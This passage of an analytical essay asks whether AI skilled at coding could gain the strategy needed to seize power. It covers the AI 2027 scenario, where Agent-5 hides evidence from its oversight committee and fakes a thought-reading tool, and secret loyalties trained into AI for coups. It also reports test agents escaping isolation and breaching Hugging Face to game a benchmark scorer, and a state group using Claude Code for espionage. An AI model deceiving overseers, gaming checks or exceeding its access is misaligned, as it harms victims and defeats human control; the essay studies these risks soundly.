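Lee compares what evolution selected for in humans with what companies can train into AI. Good long-term judgment helped prehistoric people survive, so evolution had hundreds of thousands of years to improve it. Talent for engineering helped much less, because once somebody invented the spear, everyone else could copy it. Lee suspects that humans are therefore much worse engineers than they realize, just as they struggle to add 3,141,593 and 2,718,282 in their heads despite having tens of billions of neurons. AI companies, by contrast, can evaluate engineering quickly but would have to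 wait years to find out whether a long-term decision was wise.

Gooen thinks strategy is easier to check than this. A company could test whether a system predicts what particular experts would conclude after deliberation, how accurately it forecasts events, or how well it plays a strategy game such as *Civilization 5*. He adds that AI has improved at aspects of coding that are hard to verify, such as simplicity and ease of maintenance. These tests would expose many bad strategists but not all of them, because a system could forecast accurately and still be unable to hold a coalition together.

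In a comment on Lee's post, Seth Herd objected that people acquire wisdom more by paying attention to other people's successes and failures than by making decisions and waiting for the results, and that an AI can do the same. Lee thought this was a very good point, but he doubted that an AI would gain much wisdom this way. He argued that people tend to repeat stories that are surprising or confirm their beliefs, and that a learner already needs some judgment to draw the right lessons. He guessed that an unwise person who spent decades studying other people's experiences might end up one standard deviation wiser. He also fell back on a more modest claim, that there is no strong reason to expect AI to overtake humans at engineering and at wisdom at exactly the same time.

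Later evidence supports Lee's modest claim. When he wrote it, he thought the best generative AI was equally poor at coding and judgment. Coding has since improved greatly, while METR's November results suggest that judgment has lagged behind.

Lee thought an AI that was bad at strategy could still be dangerous. An AI with mediocre intuitions might make superhuman decisions because it could think about them for much longer and would be less prone to overconfidence. It might also build a second AI that was a much better strategist but, through unwise mistakes, give it the wrong goals. And if an AI could engineer self-replicating machines, Lee wrote, "even a chatbot-like level of strategizing might be enough" for it to take over the world. That would contradict benwr's "no sooner" claim, but Lee gives no evidence that anyone could build such machines, so it is only a possible exception.

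Lee's one reassuring conclusion is that methods of controlling an untrustworthy AI are more likely to work if it is a poor strategist. Herd considered whether an early AI might botch a takeover attempt and shock people into being alert enough to prevent another. He thought this would take luck and was "moderately unlikely", because he expects AI to outpace humans in every domain fairly quickly.

There are other reasons not to count on such a warning. The AI would have to be capable enough to make a serious attempt but not capable enough to do irreparable damage. People would also have to recognize it as an attempt. If an agent copied itself to an outside server, its developers might take this for a software fault, fix it and carry on. An AI that knew it was a bad strategist might also delay its attempt.

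### Whether an AI could hire a strategist

The point about hiring people is also a problem for benwr's own threshold. If an agent can pay someone to solve a Rubik's Cube, perhaps it can also pay someone to plan. Political consultants, lobbyists and retired generals already sell strategic advice, and an AI that was excellent at coding and finance might earn enough to buy it.

Strategy is harder to buy than a solved Rubik's cube, because a client who is bad at strategy may not be able to tell a good plan from a bad one, whereas anyone can see whether a cube is solved. An adviser might also be working for somebody else, or might go to the police after finding out what the plan is for. To avoid these problems, the AI would have to choose its advisers well, keep them loyal and make sure none of them learned too much. This is delegation, which benwr counts as a strategic skill. An agent with no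 strategic skill probably couldn't buy any, but one with a moderate amount might be able to buy a lot more.

Much of this difficulty disappears if a human is in charge, because people who already want power need an AI only for the parts of their plan that they can't carry out themselves.

### Leaders who already have authority

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organization Forethought. They consider how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to try. These people already have authority or access, so the AI wouldn't have to win it for them.

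Anyone planning a coup today needs soldiers to follow orders, civil servants to carry out the new government's decisions, and workers to keep the economy running. Even a dictator depends on these people, and they can refuse. Davidson and his co-authors argue that advanced AI could remove this check by replacing them with systems loyal to the leader alone. They are most worried about the armed forces, where robots and autonomous weapons could replace soldiers. AI could also help a leader before any open seizure of power by increasing the state's capacity for surveillance, censorship and targeting opponents.

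Suppose that a plot depends on 20 officers, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that all 20 go along with it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If AI systems that always obey replace 17 of the officers, the chance rises to 0.9³, or about 73%. The systems make the plot safer for its leader without having to persuade anyone or think of a strategy, because the leader has fewer people to persuade.

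Secret loyalties could have a similar effect. The leader of an AI company might train systems to serve him while they appear to serve their users, and AI systems that do AI research could pass this loyalty on to their successors. A government might test these systems and buy them for its army without finding the loyalty. Hiding it from auditors would take a lot of technical skill. The systems would also have to avoid revealing it, but for that they might only need to behave normally until they received an order.

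Davidson and his co-authors also consider a small group with exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's. The group could use it to develop weapons, break into computer networks and plan a coup. The AI would then supply strategy to people who may have little strategic skill themselves. Davidson and his co-authors focus throughout on systems that surpass top human experts in areas critical to seizing power, including strategic planning, so they don't show that AI that is superhuman only at coding would be enough for a coup.

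The argument about replacing people seems to require less than that, because an AI system would only have to do the job of a soldier or an official. But those jobs involve much more than writing code. A robot that polices a hostile crowd has to work in the physical world and judge what people are about to do. A leader whose only AI was excellent coding agents would still depend on human soldiers. So this route to a coup requires AI with a broad range of ordinary working skills, but not a leader's skills.

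The leader would also have to get the systems deployed. Legislators and generals could object to weapons that obey one person, and their best chance to do so would be before the weapons were in service. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AI companies make and enforce rules against this kind of misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. AI that refused illegal orders would restore some of the protection that human soldiers provide.

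A coup of this kind would be misuse rather than an AI takeover, since a human would end up in control. But one reader of the report argued on LessWrong that anyone attempting one would probably make it very easy for AI systems with the wrong goals to seize power. The plotters would have to trust AI with the force they relied on, and they couldn't easily use people to keep it in check. If they were wrong about its loyalty, the AI would have gained its position through their political skill.

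### Novices in a laboratory

Most people who might misuse AI don't command an army or run an AI company, and they lack technical knowledge. In cyberattacks, a person can leave much of the technical work to an AI system, as the operators of an espionage campaign did with a coding agent. Biological weapons also require physical work in a laboratory, and at present a person following the AI's advice usually has to do it.

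Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much such advice helps. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and large language models (LLMs), and 76 to use the internet without LLMs. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The LLMs ran without safety classifiers to block dangerous requests.

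The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed it, too few to show clearly whether LLMs helped or hindered. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the LLM group's success rate to the internet group's ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with LLMs cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

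Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks after the trial had ended. They estimated that LLMs make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. Their model gives a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62, a range that includes no effect and a small reduction in success. It gives a probability of about 86% that LLMs provide some benefit.

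The LLM group also tended to get further before failing. It had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. This could matter for misuse even if final success rates stay the same, because someone who gets closer to the end in eight weeks might finish with more time, although anyone who gets stuck at the last step has still not made anything.

The trial's designers describe it as underpowered because the tasks proved harder than they had planned for. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group to complete the core sequence. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the lack of a significant difference is poor evidence that LLMs don't help. The pooled estimate is more useful, but Hong and colleagues chose that analysis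 after seeing how few people had succeeded.

The results are also more than a year old, and the field changes within months. The participants began with models available in June 2025 and received GPT-5 only in the last weeks of the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do, and they mention that newer systems built for biology make far fewer errors. But the trial was in some ways easier than a real attack. The researchers provided a working laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to do all of that, probably in secret.

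The models gave the LLM group usable step-by-step instructions for some tasks but often made mistakes on others. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognize a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. On the one task where the researchers could check, participants who used the models more did no better. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

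An AI that hired a human strategist would face much the same problem as these novices, because it is hard to use someone else's skill without knowing enough to judge their work. Trained biologists have that knowledge as well as practical skill, and Hong and colleagues think this may be why AI has worked better in demonstrations with experienced researchers than it did in their trial.

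## AI 2027: whether automated coding would lead to every other skill

An AI that can't plan well, or hire someone who can, might still be able to build a successor that can. Bostrom described this idea in 2014. The most detailed recent version is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean published in April 2025 with the help of the blogger Scott Alexander. In the scenario, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, automates coding in March 2027. By December it has a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

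Automated coding would lead to every other skill only if skill at coding leads to skill at AI research, and skill at AI research leads to skill at everything else, including politics. There is a fair amount of evidence about the step from coding to research, but much less about the step from research to politics. AI 2027 also gives less argument for the second step.

### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

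The scenario's forecasts come from a supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which sets out four milestones. The speed-up in the table is how much faster the company improves its algorithms with the AI's help than without it. The last two columns give median estimates.

| Milestone | What the system does | Date in the scenario | Speed-up | Time to next milestone, humans only | Time to next milestone, with AI |
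|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the company's best engineer | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the work of the best human AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than any human | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than any human | December 2027 | 2,000 | | |

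To meet the full definition of a superhuman coder, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many of these AI coders as it has human researchers, and each must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. A superintelligent researcher must be "vastly better" than the company's best researcher, which means that its lead over the best researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one, counted in doublings. If the best researcher does work worth four times as much as the median researcher's, which is two doublings, the AI's work must be worth sixteen times as much as the best researcher's. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best professionals in every field.

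Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long humans would take to get from one milestone to the next using a fixed supply of chips. They then divide that time by a speed-up that grows along the way. Humans would need 95 years for the final step, but with a speed-up that climbs from 250 to 2,000, it would take about two months.

The medians are very uncertain. The 80% interval for those 95 years runs from 2.4 years to a million years. If a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. According to a disclaimer from December 2025, the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

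### Whether coding is enough for AI research

AI researchers choose experiments, write the code for them and work out what the results mean. A superhuman coder, by definition, excels only at writing the code. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that it would make coding about a hundred times faster but research as a whole only five times faster, because people would still have to wait for experiments to finish and decide what to try next.

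Most of the fivefold gain comes from using computing power better. A company normally spreads its chips over several projects, because a single project would leave many of them idle while its team wrote code. If writing code takes almost no time, the company can give all its chips to its best project for a while, which might speed up research by 1.5 to 3 times. Smaller experiments, fewer bugs and more elaborate designs each multiply the speed by a further 1.1 to 2. Multiplying these guesses together gives 5.8, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 5.

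After that, extra code helps less and less. The company needs better judgment about which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, which researchers call research taste. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety, Lifland says taste acts as a multiplier on computing power, so a researcher with five times better taste gets five times as much out of the same experiments. As he recalls his newer model's output, unlimited coding labor with today's taste might speed up research about 15 times at most.

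That model also gives a condition for runaway improvement. Let β be the number of tenfold increases in accumulated research that the company needs to make its AI software ten times as efficient. Let M be the number of tenfold increases in research effort that result from this gain, because more efficient software gives the AI better taste. If M is greater than β, progress accelerates even without new chips. Progress slows if M is less than β, because good ideas become harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them. For example, if β is 2, making the software ten times as efficient takes a hundred times as much accumulated research, so progress accelerates only if that gain increases research effort more than a hundredfold.

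Nobody has good measurements of M. Lifland estimates it from surveys on how much taste varies among researchers at AI companies, and from how quickly AI has gone from the bottom to the top of the human range at other tasks.

The speed-ups in the original supplement rest on similar surveys. To get from a 25-fold speed-up to a 250-fold one, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, rather than the median one. The median answer for research taste alone was 3.25 times. They squared this to get roughly 10, since the superintelligent researcher is two such jumps above the best human. Eight friends are a small sample, and they could only report on differences between people, so it is a guess that a further jump beyond the best human would bring the same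 gain.

It's also uncertain how an AI would acquire research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder already has enough of it, and a 55% chance that it lacks some research skills only because its training didn't teach them. In that case the company could build new training tasks, such as having a system with no data from the past six months predict the most promising research breakthroughs of that period. They give the remaining 30% chance to the gap being a scientific problem, which humans working alone might need 2 to 15 years to solve.

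Recent evidence suggests that AI has taken over more of the engineering in AI research than of the judgment. Anthropic reports that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though people supervised that work and the figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but METR's November results on judgment support the same conclusion.

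METR estimated that AI development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. That is well short of the fivefold speed-up for a superhuman coder, but not far from the scenario's early stages, in which AI speeds up software progress 1.5 times in early 2026. The AI Futures Project, the organization behind the scenario, estimates that actual progress has been about 70–90% as fast as it predicted.

They have since become less confident about the timing. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats coding and taste as separate skills, and its simulations range from superintelligence within months of fully automated research to an intelligence explosion that stalls until the company gets more chips. Allowing for factors the model omits, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of full coding automation, and 60% within three years. The coding milestone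 has moved closer again. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Automated coding therefore seems likely to speed up AI research a good deal, and it might lead to full automation. But full automation could take years, during which a company with superb AI programmers could still depend on people to choose the experiments.

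### How Agent-5 learns politics

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's superintelligent AI researcher, Agent-5, arrives in November 2027. Nobody has explicitly trained it in fields other than AI research, but it can quickly teach itself to exceed top human experts if it has the right materials. OpenBrain gives it the company's emails and Slack messages, and it becomes better at office politics than any group of humans.

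A committee of company leaders and government officials oversees Agent-5. Agent-5 works out what evidence would alarm the committee and makes sure none appears. It builds a fake tool for reading AI systems' thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test but wrongly reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. By December, Agent-5 is advising powerful members of Congress, Cabinet-level officials and military leaders. It hints to one politician that another might support a shared agenda, and it gives advice that slightly favors its own interests.

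The supplement's case for this leap is brief. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that once an AI is extremely good at AI research, "lots of these skills will transfer to other domains". They estimate, without giving data, that extending its abilities to every cognitive task takes about half as much progress as turning a superhuman researcher into a superintelligent one. AI Futures Project calls the conversion from AI research ability to general ability in its newer model "very rough".

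Some of the skill involved in research plausibly transfers to politics. Good researchers and good politicians both have to notice when an approach isn't working, divide large projects into parts and change plans after a surprise. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that great engineers and great scientists may share these habits and differ mainly in what they know. If the same is true of scientists and politicians, an AI that is good at research and has read everything about politics may already have most of what it needs to be good at politics.

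But much of politics is dealing with people who want different things, and AI research may provide little practice at this. Agent-5's predecessor, Agent-4, coordinates 300,000 copies of itself. This takes impressive organization, but the copies largely share its goals, so coordinating them may not teach it how to stop a rebellion.

### Two pictures of a superhuman skill

How far an AI's skill transfers depends partly on how that skill fits in with the rest of the system. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, describes two extremes for an AI that is superhuman at writing CUDA kernels, which are programs that run on graphics chips.

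At one extreme, the AI's skill at writing kernels is like a weak, narrow AI attached to it as a tool. The main AI uses the tool fluently, but the part that writes kernels draws very little on its other knowledge. At the other extreme, the AI writes superb kernels because it reasons well and has learned strategies that also work elsewhere, along with some specialist knowledge. After a little practice, it could apply much of what it had learned to a very different field, as a person could.

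If coding skill is separable from general ability, engineers could in principle put it into a small, weak model and give that model to people. People would use it less smoothly than the AI does, but they would get most of the benefit. This is close to the world that Barak and Edelman expect, in which humans have AI engineers too. If coding skill is integrated with general ability, nobody can extract it, because a small model would either write worse kernels or need to be generally capable itself. A superhuman coder might then need only a little training in strategy to become a formidable strategist.

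Greenblatt thinks most of current models' skills are much closer to separable tools, particularly the skills they have trained on most. He expects their skills to become more integrated as the models improve, and to be mostly integrated by the time AI can do nearly all human cognitive work. The first superhuman coder might arrive years before then, so it is unclear how integrated its skills would be.

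Even an AI whose coding skill was separate from its other skills could write software for other tasks. It could program a chess engine without playing chess well, because the rules of chess let the engine learn from millions of practice games. It could also write software to predict how legislators will vote, but the software would need records to learn from, and its predictions wouldn't show the AI how to change anyone's mind.

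### What would count as evidence of transfer

New models often improve on coding, mathematics and science at the same time, but this doesn't prove that skill in one spreads to the others. If a company doubled the coding and negotiation practice it gave each new model, both scores would rise even if neither kind of practice affected the other. Both would also rise if each new model were larger and trained on more text. Barak observes that the best coding models learn from very general data, which suggests that broad training may improve coding more than coding practice improves other skills.

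Outsiders rarely know enough about a model's training to tell these explanations apart. OpenAI's o3 model, released in 2025, was very good at working out where a photograph had been taken. It seemed that o3 might have picked up this skill without specific training, but photographs with location data are easy to collect, so OpenAI may well have trained it on the task. And earlier models without o3's training in reasoning were almost as good at it.

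A controlled experiment would be more informative. A company could take two copies of one model, train one further on code and the other for just as long on something else, and then compare how well they negotiate. It could also count how many examples each copy needs to learn an unfamiliar game, since a superhuman coder might start out bad at politics but learn it unusually fast.

Current models are more capable in some fields than in others, which is some evidence against strong transfer from coding to other skills. Companies have trained their models heavily on code, so if coding skill transferred easily, the gaps that METR expects between fields should be smaller. Those gaps don't rule out weaker transfer, because a model could start far behind in a field and still improve there whenever it improved at coding.

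### Reed's objection

Automated researchers might not need their coding skills to transfer to other fields, because they could deliberately train a successor in politics or business. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed argues that they would have nothing to train it on. He accepts that superintelligence is possible and that AI may soon automate AI research, but he denies that automated research inside a datacenter would quickly produce superintelligence in every field. He thinks it would be great news if he were right, and he warns readers to allow for wishful thinking.

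Reed first claims that AI systems become good at what they practice. Language models could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but were nowhere near able to practice law. AI companies also seem to add skills one at a time. Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks, describes an engineer spending a week on each task to fix a single failure in a leading model. Reed argues that if training generalized well, the companies would have shown this by now. His evidence fits Greenblatt's separable tool, but it is weaker than he suggests, because a company that knows about a specific failure has good reason to train on it directly, even if training on other things would eventually fix it too.

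Automated researchers could also produce millions of such tasks if they knew what success looked like. Reed doubts they would know, because for most kinds of work the internet contains descriptions, commentary and advice but no record of people actually doing the work. Programming is an exception because the code programmers leave behind is the work itself. He compares training language models on most other jobs to training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games. Claude, for example, can write persuasively about strategy in the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. He thinks even a system that could predict every word of a Robert Caro biography wouldn't know how to become president.

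Politics is a less clear example than he suggests. Much of a politician's or lobbyist's work consists of words, so speeches, letters and draft laws record the work as well as describe it. A company's email archive shows who asked for what, who objected and who gave in. But the most delicate conversations often leave no record, and no archive shows what would have happened if someone had made a different offer.

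If the records don't exist, the researchers might try to simulate them. In AI 2027, Agent-4 trains mostly in simulations, with some real AI research tasks added, so the scenario depends on simulation working for at least some skills. Reed borrows his reply from the economists Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises, who argued that no central planner could know what millions of people want before they reveal it through what they buy and sell. An AI can't look up customers' reactions to a product nobody has offered them. Simulated reactions are guesses, and if they are wrong, the AI learns the wrong lesson.

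Reed illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours to play. He spends weeks preparing a strategy for each game, but his predictions are worthless within about five minutes because the other players don't behave as he expected.

His argument is strongest for situations without precedent. A model trained on a great deal of human writing might simulate an ordinary salary negotiation fairly well, but it would have much less relevant writing to draw on when simulating how a parliament would respond to an AI seeking control of the army.

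The researchers would also need to know whether their training had worked. Reed relies here on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix problems in real software, and he cites a finding that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions its automatic grader accepts. A laboratory test of the ability to win a presidential election would probably mislead researchers much more than a coding test does. Reed imagines Claude 8 using only such a test to find out whether it has made Claude 9 a better candidate. The scores could keep rising while the ability to win real votes stayed the same, which he calls a Goodhart singularity.

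Companies have faced this difficulty in coding and still made progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that it is hard to check automatically whether code is clean, secure and faithful to what a scientist wanted, and that a superhuman coder would have to meet that standard. The method used to train it to do so might also work for other skills that are hard to score. But a programmer can read code and explain what is wrong with it, while a candidate who loses an election may never find out which speech was responsible.

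### Learning faster and learning on the job

People enter politics with some general ability and learn as they go, without thousands of practice elections, so perhaps automated researchers could build an AI that learns at least as efficiently. Reed answers that greater efficiency is useless where there is no data, because any multiple of zero is zero. He also doubts that learning algorithms have improved as much as people think, and attributes many of the gains to better data.

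There is usually some relevant data, however. An AI with no record of a particular negotiation still has records of thousands of others, and a person would use that kind of experience. Reed's answer is persuasive only if the available experience is so different from the new task that even an excellent learner couldn't use it.

The more serious possibility is continual learning, in which an AI keeps learning after deployment. It could leave the datacenter knowing little about politics and quickly learn what it needed. Reed replies that researchers couldn't tell which learning algorithm was best without a varied set of real problems to test them on. An isolated datacenter doesn't have the range of problems that evolution had when it shaped human learning.

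Researchers could partly test a model's ability to learn new skills by removing everything about a particular game, language or branch of science from its training, then measuring how quickly it learned that subject. They could do this for hundreds of subjects without giving the model any contact with the outside world. A model that did well on all of them might still do badly among people who lie to it or change their behavior when they notice what it is doing, but it would probably have a good start.

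AI companies' systems also already work for customers, and each new use can provide practice. Reed agrees, and he thinks superintelligence will come from this kind of deployment, one field at a time. Companies might recreate parts of the economy for the data, for example by building factories and paying workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. His disagreement with AI 2027 is therefore largely about speed and secrecy. If AI had to learn politics by taking part in it, people outside the company would have a chance to notice its skills developing.

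AI 2027 partly concedes the point about experience in a note, which says that by mid-2028 Agent-5 has spent only a few months in most professions. According to the note, Agent-5 would make up for this by having read every book on every subject, putting enormous amounts of reasoning into each decision and learning faster than any human. For a short period, some people would still be better at a few niche skills. Reed's argument suggests that political leadership, which is not a niche skill, could also be one of the skills where people remain better.

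### How much real-world practice would slow things down

The length of the delay depends on how much of the work has to happen at normal speed. Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes research 25 times faster, but 20% of the work of gaining a skill consists of real-world trials that can't be sped up. Gaining the skill then takes 0.2 + 0.8/25 = 0.232 of the original time, so it is about 4.3 times faster. If the trials make up 50% of the work, it is only about 1.9 times faster. Even if the research took no time at all, the speedups would be only 5 times and 2 times.

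This is Amdahl's law, which Kokotajlo and Lifland discuss as an objection to their speed-ups for AI research. They reply that an AI with better judgment would choose more valuable experiments, so the time people now spend on a task isn't a fixed limit. The same could be true of politics. If an AI learned twice as much from each trial, it would need half as many, and in the 20% example the whole job would run about 7.6 times faster.

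An AI could also run many trials at once. A million copies could test a million ways of asking for a donation in an afternoon. But they would still have to wait until the next election to see its result, and five years to see whether an alliance lasts that long. An AI might therefore become very persuasive long before it learned to hold a coalition together.

The final step in the forecast is especially sensitive to delays of this kind because it compresses 95 years of human work into about two months. If 1% of that work had to happen at normal speed, the step would take about 13 months, and if 10% did, it would take more than nine years. Nobody knows the percentage, and it would differ from skill to skill, but a forecast of two months requires it to be almost zero for every skill that counts towards superintelligence.

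### How much political skill the scenario needs

But an AI wouldn't have to be superintelligent at everything to take over. In a box on "superpersuasion", AI 2027 says that it deliberately avoids claiming that an AI could talk anyone into anything. In the scenario, Agent-5 does ordinary lobbying and corporate politics, only much better than the best humans. AI 2027 adds that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics, strategy or charisma than a typical corporate lobbyist.

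This makes the scenario much easier to defend against Reed. Existing text and a few months of practice might be enough for an AI to learn to write clear memos, work out what each official wants and offer useful favors. Agent-5 also has a receptive audience, because the committee decided months ago that things were probably fine, China is only three months behind, and Agent-5 gives better technical advice than anyone else. Its skill at research and engineering makes people want to give it more authority, so it has less persuading to do.

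But unlike a typical lobbyist, Agent-5 has to hide a plan to take over the country from colleagues whose job is to look for one. It has to do this for about two years, until robots can run the economy without people. It relies partly on technical deception, such as the fake tool for reading its thoughts, and partly on knowing what would make people suspicious. At the end of 2027 humans could probably still switch it off, so it doesn't attempt an open coup, and one serious mistake could ruin the plan.

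The scenario also depends on decisions that the AI doesn't control. Before Agent-5 exists, researchers find signs that Agent-4, which is already better at AI research than any human, is deceiving them. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. In the alternative ending of AI 2027, two members vote the other way. OpenBrain then cuts off the shared memory that lets the copies coordinate, outside experts help expose Agent-4's lies, and a small group of humans stays in control.

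## Cyberattacks by AI agents in 2025 and 2026, and what technical skill achieved

No AI is known to have practiced politics as Agent-5 does, but AI agents have already broken into real organizations. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, predicted that hacking would be among the first AI skills to matter between states, and that AI hacking would scare people before AI bioterrorism did. He reasoned that AI was improving especially quickly at coding, that hacking requires no laboratory supplies, and that there are more hackers than would-be terrorists.

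Coding skill carries over to hacking more easily than to politics. To fix a fault in software or exploit one, a person has to work out what the program actually does, not what its author intended. Success at hacking is also easy to check, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't. Reed's objection about training data is weak here, because a simulated network can run the same software as a real one, though it usually has no human defenders.

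### A spying campaign with people in charge

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organizations' networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group, which the company calls GTG-1002, was Chinese and state-sponsored. It targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

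People chose the targets, when to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, and which data to take. Claude did most of the work between those decisions, and Anthropic estimates its share of all the tactical work at 80–90%. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. At ten minutes for every four hours, one person could in principle supervise 24 such attacks at once. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools, so Claude contributed speed and the ability to work for long stretches more than new techniques.

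The persuasion in the campaign came from the human operators, who told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because it went on for so long. Over ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them, notified the victims and worked with the authorities. By then the group had stolen data and had apparently passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying, so the bans may not have ended the harm. Anthropic doesn't name the victims or say what they lost, so it is hard to judge how serious the attacks were.

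Bans also work only against attackers who use a company's own service. A group can avoid them by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, found in internal tests that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at cyber tasks. AISI has since measured a smaller gap, though it doesn't know whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

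### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although no person had told them to. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into an assigned program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag.

Many of the agents were stuck. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from that group. Some tasks were impossible, which the benchmark's designers hadn't intended.

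Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

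The agents were trying to get a passing score. They had already found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack showed great technical skill, but it gained them nothing because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check.

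The agents were also well organized at times. One sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. It appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that might ruin those agents' own chances of passing. Agents agreed on words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another's work, though some ignored requests to pause.

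Delegation is on benwr's list of strategic skills, and the recruiting looks a little like politics. But these recruits were much easier to win over than people with competing interests. Most of them ran on the same internal research model, they faced the same benchmark, and METR found that they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents active on the board in the hours before the attack, over 90% soon joined it, though agents often recognized that it was outside their task. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, as posted on LessWrong, mentions one that refused to take part.

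The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's technical report adds that they downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for several of Hugging Face's internal systems. They separately gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruder tampered with the company's public models or datasets.

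The agents' aim may have limited the damage more than their lack of ability. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An attacker with the same access who wanted to do harm could have done much more damage.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It then used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. Barak and Edelman expected this kind of defense. But the commercial models that Hugging Face tried first refused to help, because their safeguards couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. It had to use an open-weight model instead, and the openness that made this model useful to a victim also makes such models hard to keep from attackers.

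Luck may have helped too. A large share of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator METR identified, and METR doesn't know why.

OpenAI was slower to respond. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. After the agents caused an outage on 4 July, engineers fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day, the agents had built a new message board. OpenAI didn't link its agents to the breach until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

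METR's account has its own limits. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. The investigators also had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and they describe these agents as often unreliable.

### Pressure on a software maintainer

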